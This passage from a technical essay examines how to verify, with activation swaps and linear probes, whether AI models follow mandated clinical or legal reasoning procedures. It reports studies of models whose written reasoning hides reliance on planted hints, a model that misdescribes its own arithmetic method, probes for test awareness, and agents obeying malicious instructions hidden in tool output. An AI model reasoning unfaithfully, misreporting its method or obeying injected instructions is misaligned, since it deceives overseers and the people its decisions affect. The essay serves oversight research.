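Swaps also help with the case of the 78-year-old whose age and diabetes give her three points and whose cardiologist favours the drug. Rerunning the model on altered versions of her case could not show what it did in the original run. A tester can instead repeat that run with the same letter and guideline, replacing only the model's internal score with the score of 0 from a healthy 60-year-old's case. If the recommendation disappears, the model was relying on the score.

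If the recommendation stays the same, the model may have ignored the score and deferred to the cardiologist, or it may recommend the drug whenever either the score or the cardiologist supports it. In the second case, overwriting only the score or only the cardiologist's opinion changes nothing, so the tester has to overwrite both in the same run. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their standard example is two stones that hit a window at the same time, each hard enough to break it.

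The either-or model did not follow the guideline for this patient. It counted her points correctly, and that count would have been enough for the decision on its own. But no lower score would have changed the decision, so the production claim is false and the run is a deviation.

### How finely must the steps match?

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the total, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. The model combines them and gets 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method that children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The explanation is a correct way to add, and presumably common in the training data, but it doesn't describe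 what the researchers found in the network. (Their tracing method has limits of its own. By their estimate, it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

In terms of causal abstraction, the school method has a variable, the carry, that the parallel paths lack. A tester could look for it by taking the carry from 32 + 51, where it is 0, and putting it into 36 + 59. If the network uses the school method, its answer should change from 95 to 85. If the tester can't find any part of the network whose transplant has this effect, the network isn't carrying.

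This would not matter for most regulated work, since no guideline prescribes how to add 2 and 1. The procedure has to be written at the level of detail the mandate requires, which causal abstraction allows. Geiger and colleagues show that every match between a procedure and a network can be broken down into ignoring some variables, merging others, and treating different values as the same. A tester can therefore ignore how the network adds up the points, as long as the total has the effect the procedure specifies. In the payroll test, the tester would swap the variable for the auditor's expectation and could leave the arithmetic behind it unexamined.

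A coarse description of the procedure is easier for a network to satisfy. The coarsest description has no steps, only the case as input and the recommendation as output. Every network that gives the right answers fits it, so certifying that a network fits it would provide no evidence about the network's method. Somebody has to decide which steps count before the testing starts, and that person should probably be a clinician or a lawyer, not the engineer who runs the swaps.

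For the park rule, that decision is itself a legal question. The text-first procedure has one variable for what the ordinary meaning implies (banned, allowed or unclear) and another for what the purpose implies. It predicts that replacing the purpose with that of another rule will not change the answer when the text is clear, but may change it when the text is unclear. Lawyers disagree about when a text is clear, so two of them could write down different procedures and reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

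### Several procedures can fit one network

Suppose a network computes the older stroke score, subtracts the point for sex, and applies a single threshold to the result. A tester who swaps the number before the subtraction will find a perfect match with the older procedure, while one who swaps it afterward will find a perfect match with the newer procedure. Both descriptions of the network are correct, so the question of which guideline it really follows has no single answer.

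In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that this is common in very small networks, where they could search exhaustively for matches. One of their tasks was "exclusive or", answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is yes. A network could, for example, check that at least one input is yes and that they aren't both yes, or it could check whether the inputs are both yes or both no and reverse the answer. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they tested two candidate procedures and found 159 perfect matches, some for each procedure. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one perfect match.

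The search does rule out some explanations. For another of these networks, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for exclusive or, and only four fitted perfectly. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once also had fewer competing explanations, up to about four tasks, which offers some hope for language models that learn a great many. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show that it does. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 sub-networks in the last few layers that each reproduced what those layers do.

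Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one true description of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares networks to living things, which biologists describe as molecules, cells or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain. It argues that researchers should judge a description by how well it supports prediction and intervention for their purpose.

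This is reasonable advice for compliance work, where the purpose is fairly definite. A hospital needs to know that the guideline's procedure fits its model and that the deviations it worries about, such as deferring to the cardiologist, do not. It doesn't need the only correct account of the model. A tester should therefore search for the forbidden procedures as thoroughly as for the mandated one, because an IIA of 98% for the guideline would be little evidence that the model followed it if deference also fitted at 98%.

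### When the matching does the work

The search for a match can be too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if testers may use any mathematical function, however complicated, to match variables to activations, then any procedure for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that each layer preserves enough detail to tell any two inputs apart and can lead to every possible answer, and that the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models roughly satisfy these conditions.

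If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated matching function can work out the input from them. It can then carry out the procedure itself and choose activations that make the network produce the required answer. The swap can therefore succeed even if the network does none of the reasoning.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice on Pythia, a family of small open language models. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The procedure is to work out whether the giver was named first or second, then pick the other name. With a flexible matching function, this procedure reached an IIA of 100% on untrained networks with random weights. It could also be matched to the smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

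Linear matching, which allows only rotations and similar simple changes of coordinates, gave much more sensible results. Its score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and was close to perfect only for the fully trained model. Most researchers already use only linear matching because they assume that networks store information linearly, but there is good evidence that some information is stored in other ways. A linear test could therefore miss the stroke score in a network that does use it, and nobody has a principled rule for how much extra flexibility to allow.

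A tester should still fix the form of the matching function before seeing any results, and repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the guideline's procedure also "fits" the random copy, the method can't show that the trained network follows it. The tester should also check the match on kinds of patient left out of the search, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect match exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a match as a form of extreme overfitting.

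In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can change the answer as predicted by activating a dormant pathway, one that has no influence on ordinary inputs. Such a match shows what the network could do, but not how it actually produced its answer. Other researchers replied that the match can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model, but that doesn't help an examiner who wants to know how a particular recommendation came about.

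### Networks that mix procedures or switch between them

A model may also use different procedures for different cases. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studied this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had summed them all by layer 11. No single procedure fully described the layers in between. Adding the first two numbers before the third described them better than the other orders did, but the network seemed to represent different partial sums for different inputs.

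They then ask whether an IIA of 70% means that the procedure is mostly right or that it is a thoroughly misleading account of the network. In the stroke example, that figure could come from a model that counts points for most patients but defers to a specialist's opinion whenever the letter contains one, or from a model that uses the score loosely for everyone. A hospital could fix the first model by removing opinions from the letters, but that wouldn't fix the second.

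Pîslar and colleagues tell such cases apart by recording the result of every swap for every pair of inputs, instead of only the average. They then look for groups of inputs within which one procedure fits almost perfectly, and assign that procedure to the group. Any inputs left over get a description with no steps, which always fits. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single procedures perfectly accounted for at most half the inputs. Combining two procedures raised this to 75% in one comparison and 88% in another.

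A regulator learns more from the share of cases that the mandated procedure explains than from an average IIA. But Pîslar and colleagues group the cases by the results of the swaps, so a hospital can't tell in advance which group the next patient's case will fall into. The groups become useful only if someone can describe them beforehand, for instance as "letters that contain a specialist's opinion", and confirm the description on new cases.

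Mixing within a single case is harder to detect. Suppose the score alone would make the model 60% likely to recommend the drug, and the cardiologist's opinion raises this to 90%. IIA depends only on the most probable answer, so it would not show this difference. The tester would have to compare probabilities, which the general theory permits, and decide how much influence from outside the guideline is acceptable. Under ISA 520, auditors make a similar judgement about differences from the ledger, but no clinical guideline sets a figure for acceptable outside influence.

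The networks that Sutter, Pîslar, Méloux and their colleagues tested all answer at once, whereas a model that reasons in writing keeps part of the procedure in its text. If it has already written "total: 3" and a tester overwrites the score in its activations, the model can read the 3 again from that text. The swap would then fail even though the model is following the guideline, so the tester would have to change the written total as well.

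Swaps also take at least two runs each and require altering the model mid-run, which hospitals are unlikely to do for every patient. They are better suited to sorting a set of test cases into compliant runs and deviations. A probe, which only reads the activations, could then learn from those labels.

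## How is a probe for a reasoning procedure built, and what can mislead it?

A probe's reliability depends on the labels on the runs it learns from. It learns whatever best separates the two labelled groups of runs, which may be the wording of the prompt, the topic of the case or the answer rather than the procedure.

### Collecting and labelling the runs

In the park example, interpreters must apply the text of a rule where it is clear, so a model that admits the ambulance because of the rule's purpose has deviated. The probe has to separate purpose-based runs from text-based ones. A run's vocabulary is a poor guide to its method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), American judges of both schools may use the same tools, such as ordinary meaning, surrounding provisions and legislative history, but differ in the order and weight they give them.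 Defining the methods by what the answer depends on is safer. A run is text-based if changing the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" would change the answer and changing the rule's purpose would not. It is purpose-based if the reverse is true.

Some runs will draw on both a rule's text and its purpose. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave four models short stories about four rules, including the park rule, and asked how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule. Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings. In stories already published online, breaking the text moved the ratings by roughly 3.1 to 4.2 points and breaking the purpose moved them by 1.7 to 2.6. In newly written stories with the same structure, the ranges were 2.6 to 3.5 for text and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. A label with only two values therefore simplifies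 what models do, and the balance between text and purpose can shift with the wording. The designer has to decide whether to drop the mixed runs, give them their own label or have the probe predict how much each run relied on text or purpose.

The choice of cases matters just as much. If every case resembles the ambulance, all the text-based runs end in a ban and all the purpose-based runs end in admission, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the answer. Nunes and colleagues crossed text with purpose in their stories, and the same design works here:

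| Who enters the park | Text-based answer | Purpose-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance collecting a patient | Ban | Admit |
| A brass band rehearsing at dawn | Admit | Ban |
| A car racing round the paths | Ban | Ban |
| A visitor with a book | Admit | Admit |

With equal numbers of ambulances and brass bands, the answer predicts the method no better than chance. In the last two rows, both methods lead to the same answer. A supervisor most needs the probe in cases like these, which are also the hardest to label.

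The easiest way to get labelled examples is to tell the model which method to use. The researcher tells it to follow a rule's text in half the runs and the rule's purpose in the other half, and can produce thousands of examples in a day. But the two halves then differ in the instruction as well as the method, so the probe may detect only the instruction. The model may also ignore the instruction, or may already have been using that method without it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five models' ordinary judgements under 56 rules with narrow and broad readings, which it equates with textualism and purposivism. Most models leaned towards the broad reading by default, though this varied by rule. Telling these models to read broadly may change little except the prompt. Probes trained on instructed behaviour can also do worse when a model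 behaves that way unprompted, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found for lying.

Labels can also come from the dataset a case belongs to. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes excerpts from judicial opinions labelled by whether the court applies the plain-meaning rule or relies on dictionaries. If researchers run a model on textualist and purposivist opinions and reuse labels of this kind, the labels will describe what the judges wrote, and a model can read a textualist opinion without reasoning like a textualist. The two sets of opinions will probably also differ in court, decade and subject.

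The third source is intervention. The researcher swaps the model's internal value for the text or the purpose, as in the tests of causal abstraction, and labels the run by which swap changes the answer. Only this label is directly about the production claim. It requires several extra runs per case, and it may be wrong if the tester swapped the wrong part of the network. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such labels for a simpler question, training probes to predict whether transplanting a given activation vector would recover the answer. A sensible compromise for the statutes would be to use instructions to produce varied runs, keep only those where a swap confirms the method, and test the probe on prompts with no instruction.

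### Fitting the probe and setting the threshold

The designer next chooses a layer and a token at which to record the activations. Nobody can tell in advance which layer will work best, so researchers usually try many. They should pick the layer on one set of statutes and report the result on another, because the best of 40 layers will look good partly by luck. The choice of token also limits what the probe can detect. A probe at the last token of the prompt can at most detect how the model is about to reason, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

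For each run, the probe turns the recorded vector *h* into a probability *p* that the run was purpose-based:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. Suppose *h* had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.77. To fit the probe, a program looks for the weights that minimise

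−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where *y* is 1 for a purpose-based run and 0 for a text-based one. The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part, whose strength λ the designer sets, discourages large weights. It matters because a vector may contain 5,000 numbers while the researcher has only a few hundred runs. In that situation some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training runs is worthless as evidence.

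Probes come in several variants. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear probes with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and with probes on sparse autoencoder features. Each of these features is a learned direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and can often be given a readable description. Such descriptions would help a reviewer, but no variant can make up for bad training labels.

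The test set should contain statutes and wordings that the probe has never encountered, because wording can strongly affect a probe. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of test-like and ordinary framing, and computed a direction in activation space for each. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Two directions from different framings averaged 0.37. Larger models even appeared more or less aware of testing depending on the framing, with correlations between size and apparent awareness running from +0.94 to −0.82 across three framings of the same four models. Adding more framings made the comparison more reliable, but adding more tasks barely helped. A probe trained on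 "apply the plain words" may therefore differ a good deal from one trained on "read the statute literally", so the training set should include many such phrasings.

Finally, the designer sets the threshold at which the probe raises a flag. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few compliant cases with the highest scores.

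The designer needs many compliant cases to certify that a threshold keeps the false-positive rate low. If the designer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* compliant cases, the true false-positive rate can exceed a limit α only if all *m* scores fell below the top α of the distribution. The probability of that is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep it below 5%, the designer needs 59 cases for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%. The cases must be independent, so ten wordings of one statute count as one case. They must also resemble the cases that come later. Thresholds that Gao set for a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases.

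If the probe takes readings at several points in a run, false alarms accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate per reading, ten independent readings would flag about 40% of compliant runs. Readings from the same run are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower. Even so, the designer should set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per run, not per token.

### A perfect score for three kinds of reasoning

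Sahoo, Jain and colleagues show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) how a probe can pass every ordinary test without detecting the method of reasoning. They asked whether a model represents three classical kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction applies a rule to reach a conclusion that must follow, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the best explanation of some facts.

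The researchers tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, on 750 tasks, 250 from each of three benchmarks. They labeled logic puzzles from LogiQA 2.0 as deductive, science questions from ARC-Challenge as inductive, and tasks from αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations, as abductive. They turned off the model's thinking mode and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe at layer 32 classified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out tasks.

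They then tried to find out what the probe had detected. A second probe, trained to name the benchmark, was also 100% accurate. The abductive tasks have two answer options and the others have four, but accuracy stayed near perfect when they left the abductive tasks out. They then used linear regression to predict each activation vector from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

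They ran two further tests. They compared the model's written reasoning with a short description of each kind, and the closest description was the expected one for 42.5% of tasks. The model answered 86% of the tasks correctly, so they concluded that it reasons in largely the same way throughout. In the other test, called steering, they added a vector to the activations that pointed from the average for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. They then checked whether the model now solved tasks it had previously got wrong. It solved 40.0% of them, against an average of 31.7% with 20 random vectors of the same length. Five of the 20 random vectors would have had to do at least as well for the reported p-value:

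p = (5 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) = 0.286

A difference this large would therefore be unsurprising if the direction of the vector didn't matter. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that task format explains the whole separation and that the geometry reflects no difference in how the model reasons.

### What the subtraction removes

The part of that conclusion about format is stronger than the evidence supports. Every deductive task came from LogiQA and every LogiQA task was labeled deductive, so subtracting whatever the benchmark predicts also subtracts whatever the label predicts.

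For example, suppose one number in the activations is 4, 5 and 6 on three deductive tasks and 0, 1 and 2 on three inductive ones. A probe can separate the two groups with a threshold of 3. The regression predicts the average for each benchmark, 5 and 1, and subtracting these leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both groups, so the probe can no longer separate them. This would happen whether the number reflected the layout of the question or real deduction. In general, a linear probe of this kind does no better than guessing once all the groups have the same average, and the subtraction makes their averages almost exactly equal.

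Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but leave testing this to later work.

Their better argument is that the labels must be wrong for some tasks, since a model can answer many science questions by applying a rule it knows. A probe that detected the actual method would disagree with those labels, so perfect agreement suggests that the probe detected the benchmark instead. This is persuasive about that one probe, but a different direction in the same activations might still distinguish methods.

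The other two tests don't rule this out. With 750 tasks, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the written reasoning did vary with the benchmark, though the benchmarks' subject matter could explain that. The steering test used at most 15 tasks. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, so even a vector that beat all of them would barely have reached the usual 5% level. The steering vector was also the difference between the averages of two benchmarks, so if it mostly encoded format, we wouldn't expect it to improve the reasoning. The probe used activations from before the model began writing, so it could not have detected a method that emerged during the answer.

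The study shows that the probe's perfect score is uninformative, but it does not settle whether Qwen3-14B has distinct modes of reasoning. The same problem would invalidate a statute probe trained on textualist opinions from one court and purposivist opinions from another, and statistical cleaning afterwards could not fix it.

Better data can. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two labels in the training data "perfect aliasing", and demonstrates it with a game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, which looks as if the model had hidden what it knew. But the probe had ranked almost every case backwards, as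 it would if it tracked the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It also had about twice as many training examples, and the secret bit appears in the prompt, so this was an easy case.)

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, come closer to detecting a method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to find which strings of digits a given function would turn into a target string. Sometimes the model worked backwards from the function, and sometimes it guessed whole strings and checked them, so the method varied within one kind of task. A language model labelled the method from the written reasoning and agreed with human annotation on 96 of 100 samples. A linear probe could predict the label from activations, and in one version of the model it could do so before the model had written anything. These labels support only the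 recital claim. Still, the result is a fair reason to think activations can contain information about method even when the benchmark doesn't reveal which method was used.

### Controls that fit the suspected confound

The best-known safeguard is the control task, introduced in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares the two results:

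selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A flexible probe may do well on both the real task and a control task with random labels, which means that it can memorise arbitrary labels. The gap between its accuracy on the two tasks is called selectivity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity.

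*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. The benchmark experiment is a counterexample. Sahoo and colleagues shuffled their labels as a check, and the probe performed much better with the real labels because shuffling also breaks the link between label and benchmark. A control with random labels detects a probe that is too powerful, but it does not detect a confound.

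A shuffled-label control can detect a confound only if the shuffle preserves it. Pang and Wang shuffled their labels only among prompts with the same function and the same test set. Their probe could still learn which functions usually go with guessing, and this alone gave 76% accuracy (averaged over the two methods), compared with 50% for an ordinary shuffle. The real probe did significantly better than 76%, though in the second version of the model only after the written reasoning had analysed the function. A probe with 75% accuracy would have beaten the ordinary shuffle without showing that it had learned anything beyond the confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the suspected confound was a vector's position in the reasoning, since transplants from earlier positions succeed more often. The control shuffled labels within each position,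 and all 50 probes beat it, by 0.28 AUROC on average for one model and 0.26 for the other. For the statutes, the equivalent is to shuffle labels within each statute and each phrasing of the instruction.

A second safeguard is to run a classifier that uses only the words. The usual choice, TF-IDF, counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), this method reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a probe with similar scores on those tasks may reflect only vocabulary. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), however, an attention probe did much better than word statistics.

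Word counts are a weak baseline, however. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. Activations beat TF-IDF by 0.118 AUROC, but a language model fine-tuned to read the same text was a stronger baseline than TF-IDF, and the activations did not beat every such reader. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information that the text lacks. An ideal reader who also knew the network's weights could do as well as the probe. A probe may still be useful because it may extract the information more reliably, or with fewer resources, than any reader a hospital or court actually has.

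Matching the prompts can reduce a confound before training. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. When a language model rewrote ordinary requests in the style of a test, without changing what they asked, the probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. Devbunova then trained another probe on test questions and ordinary requests, each in both formats, and the figure fell to 7.2%. Some of the confound remains, because both sets of ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and the test questions came from others, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the chats. The designer of the statute experiment can do better, because the same ambulance and statute can appear in both a text-based and a purpose-based run.

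Researchers who use a probe's direction for steering also need to test random directions, because pushing a network's activations in any direction may change its behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The probe's direction shifted it by 18 to 34 points more than the random direction did, so the effect was real, but a study without the control would have misjudged its size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls, comparing each steering vector with random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt unrelated prompts equally. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, and all three controls were near zero. Each comparison used only 20 sampled vectors, so the paper treats the comparisons as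 descriptive, not as significance tests.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a probe that has passed all these checks catches 80% of deviations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant cases. An agency runs it on 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are deviations. The probe flags 160 of the 200 deviations and misses 40. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 compliant cases, so 62% of its 258 flags are correct.

If the false-positive rate is 5%, the probe flags 490 compliant cases, and only a quarter of its flags are correct. The result also depends on how common deviations are:

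| Deviations | False-positive rate | Deviations flagged | Deviations missed | Compliant cases flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 40 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 5% | 1% | 400 | 100 | 95 | 81% |
| 5% | 5% | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies to probes in robots:

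share of correct flags = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of cases that deviate, TPR the share of deviations the probe catches, and FPR the false-positive rate. That paper recommends using the worst rates that the calibration data allow. If an agency tests the probe on 300 compliant cases and gets three false alarms, its best estimate of the false-positive rate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With 2% deviations, anywhere between 36% and 89% of the flags could be correct. The agency probably doesn't know the deviation rate either, but it could estimate that rate by running interventions on a random sample of cases.

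Tools already used for other purposes can do far worse than this. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested systems that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags as invented are real.

A flag from the 1% probe raises the chance that a case contains a deviation from 2% to 62%. That is ample reason to have a lawyer review the decision or to repeat the run with a swap, but weak grounds for calling the decision defective, since almost two in five such flags are wrong. The 62% is an average over all cases. False alarms may cluster in one area of law, and a flag there would be less likely to be correct.

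If the probe doesn't flag a case, the chance of a deviation falls from 2% to about 0.4%. The drop is small in absolute terms because the case was already 98% likely to be compliant, and the probe still misses one deviation in five. The 0.4% figure also holds only if new deviations resemble those in the test set. A model that bans the ambulance because an earlier decision in the file did so has used neither the rule's text nor its purpose, and a probe trained to separate those two methods may well not flag it.

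## Can a probe tell that the answer came by another route than the one written down?

A designer who cannot list every way a model might deviate can instead train a probe to predict whether something outside the written reasoning decided the answer. Experiments with planted hints provide the training labels. Probes trained this way do better than chance, and sometimes better than a language model that reads the same reasoning, but it is less clear what they detect.

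### Probes trained on planted hints

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, common sense and algebra. They asked each question once without a hint, and then once for every option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model itself, or a metadata tag marking that option as correct.

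Mirtaheri and Belkin label each hinted run by comparing it with the run without the hint. A run is "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its own answer, and "aligned" if it had already chosen the hinted option without any hint. For two of the three hints, they also dropped every run whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". In most of the remaining runs, the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

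The probe is a non-linear classifier called a recursive feature machine, which beat a linear probe in most settings. One version uses the activations just before the reasoning starts, and another uses the activations at the last token of the reasoning. For comparison, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, and estimated whether the probed model would have answered differently without the hint.

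The probe applied after the reasoning was tested on separating motivated runs from aligned ones, since both end in the hinted answer. It beat the text monitor for all three models, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by less for Llama. The probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor did with the whole text. When this early probe had to separate motivated runs from all others, including resistant ones, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

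The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled runs, while the monitor, GPT-5 nano, is a cheap model that was given only instructions. A stronger monitor, or one trained on the same labels, might close the gap.

### Reliance on the hint, or doubt about the question?

A hint rarely changes a model's answer when the model is confident in it. Motivated runs therefore come mostly from questions the model finds hard, while aligned runs come from all questions, so a probe that detected only uncertainty would score above 0.5. The variation between benchmarks fits this concern, since the models mostly kept their own answers on algebra problems and followed the hint most often on common-sense questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin report no probe trained on the question alone, which would have shown how much of the score comes from difficulty.

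Whether the final answer is right is another confound. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without a hint, and hints sway it equally often towards every option. Its answer is then wrong in 20% of the aligned runs. In the motivated runs it is wrong about 93% of the time, because most of the options it could be swayed towards are wrong. A detector that registered only whether the final answer was wrong would separate the two groups with

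AUROC = ½ × (1 + 0.93 − 0.20) ≈ 0.87

without any information about the hint. Real models probably give way more readily to hints that happen to be right, which would lower this figure, and no probe detects errors perfectly. But the confound is large enough that the comparison needs a control for it.

The labels are more reliable. If uncertain models changed their answers whenever the prompt changed, they would often switch to an option the hint didn't suggest, but such switches were uncommon. The hint therefore usually caused the switch, though the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies it.

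Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to recover which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen on general-knowledge questions with the expert hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. However, the probe also recovered the option accurately in runs where the model rejected the hint, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model relied on the hint.

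These labels also miss some deviations from a mandated procedure. A model might defer to the cardiologist when the letter contains an opinion and add up the points only when it doesn't. If it recommends the drug for the 78-year-old either way, its hinted run would count as aligned, and a probe trained on these labels would learn to treat that deviation as compliant. Labels made by swapping activations avoid the problem.

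### Reasoning that human annotators judged unfaithful

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested detectors against human judgement instead. They used FaithCoT-Bench, in which expert annotators marked each piece of written reasoning from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The reasoning covered logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The annotators marked 340 of the 1,303 pieces as unfaithful, and 233 of those (69%) led to wrong answers. They marked 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of the reasoning behind right answers.

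Simply knowing that an answer is wrong therefore "detects" unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of about 0.70. None of the automatic text metrics that Angdembay and colleagues tried did better. Some of this may reflect how people annotate, since the annotators could plausibly see which answers were wrong. To take correctness out of the comparison, the researchers scored right and wrong answers separately:

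| Detector | AUROC on right answers | AUROC on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-removal metric, used as intended | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prompted judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.759 (not significant) | 0.709 |
| Linear probe, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.701 | 0.616 (not significant) |

The step-removal metric deletes steps one at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, but on right answers the probability tended to change more when the reasoning was unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model that solved the problem can solve it again with a step missing, while a model defending an answer it was given cannot. On wrong answers, neither this metric nor any of the other automatic ones did detectably better than chance.

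The judge received the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer. It did well on right answers but much worse on wrong ones, where a supervisor most needs help.

The probe figures come from the best-performing layer, and they are less reliable than the judge's. When the researchers chose the layer on separate data, Llama's 0.709 fell to 0.67. Llama's 0.759 is based on only 26 unfaithful examples. The two models also succeeded on opposite halves of the problem, and a probe trained on right answers did not work on wrong ones, or vice versa (0.52 to 0.57). A hospital therefore could not validate a probe on correct recommendations and expect it to work on mistaken ones.

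The probes may still be useful alongside the judge. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's, and combining them was slightly but significantly better than using the judge alone. That result comes from 144 pieces of reasoning and one model.

### Which training examples carry over

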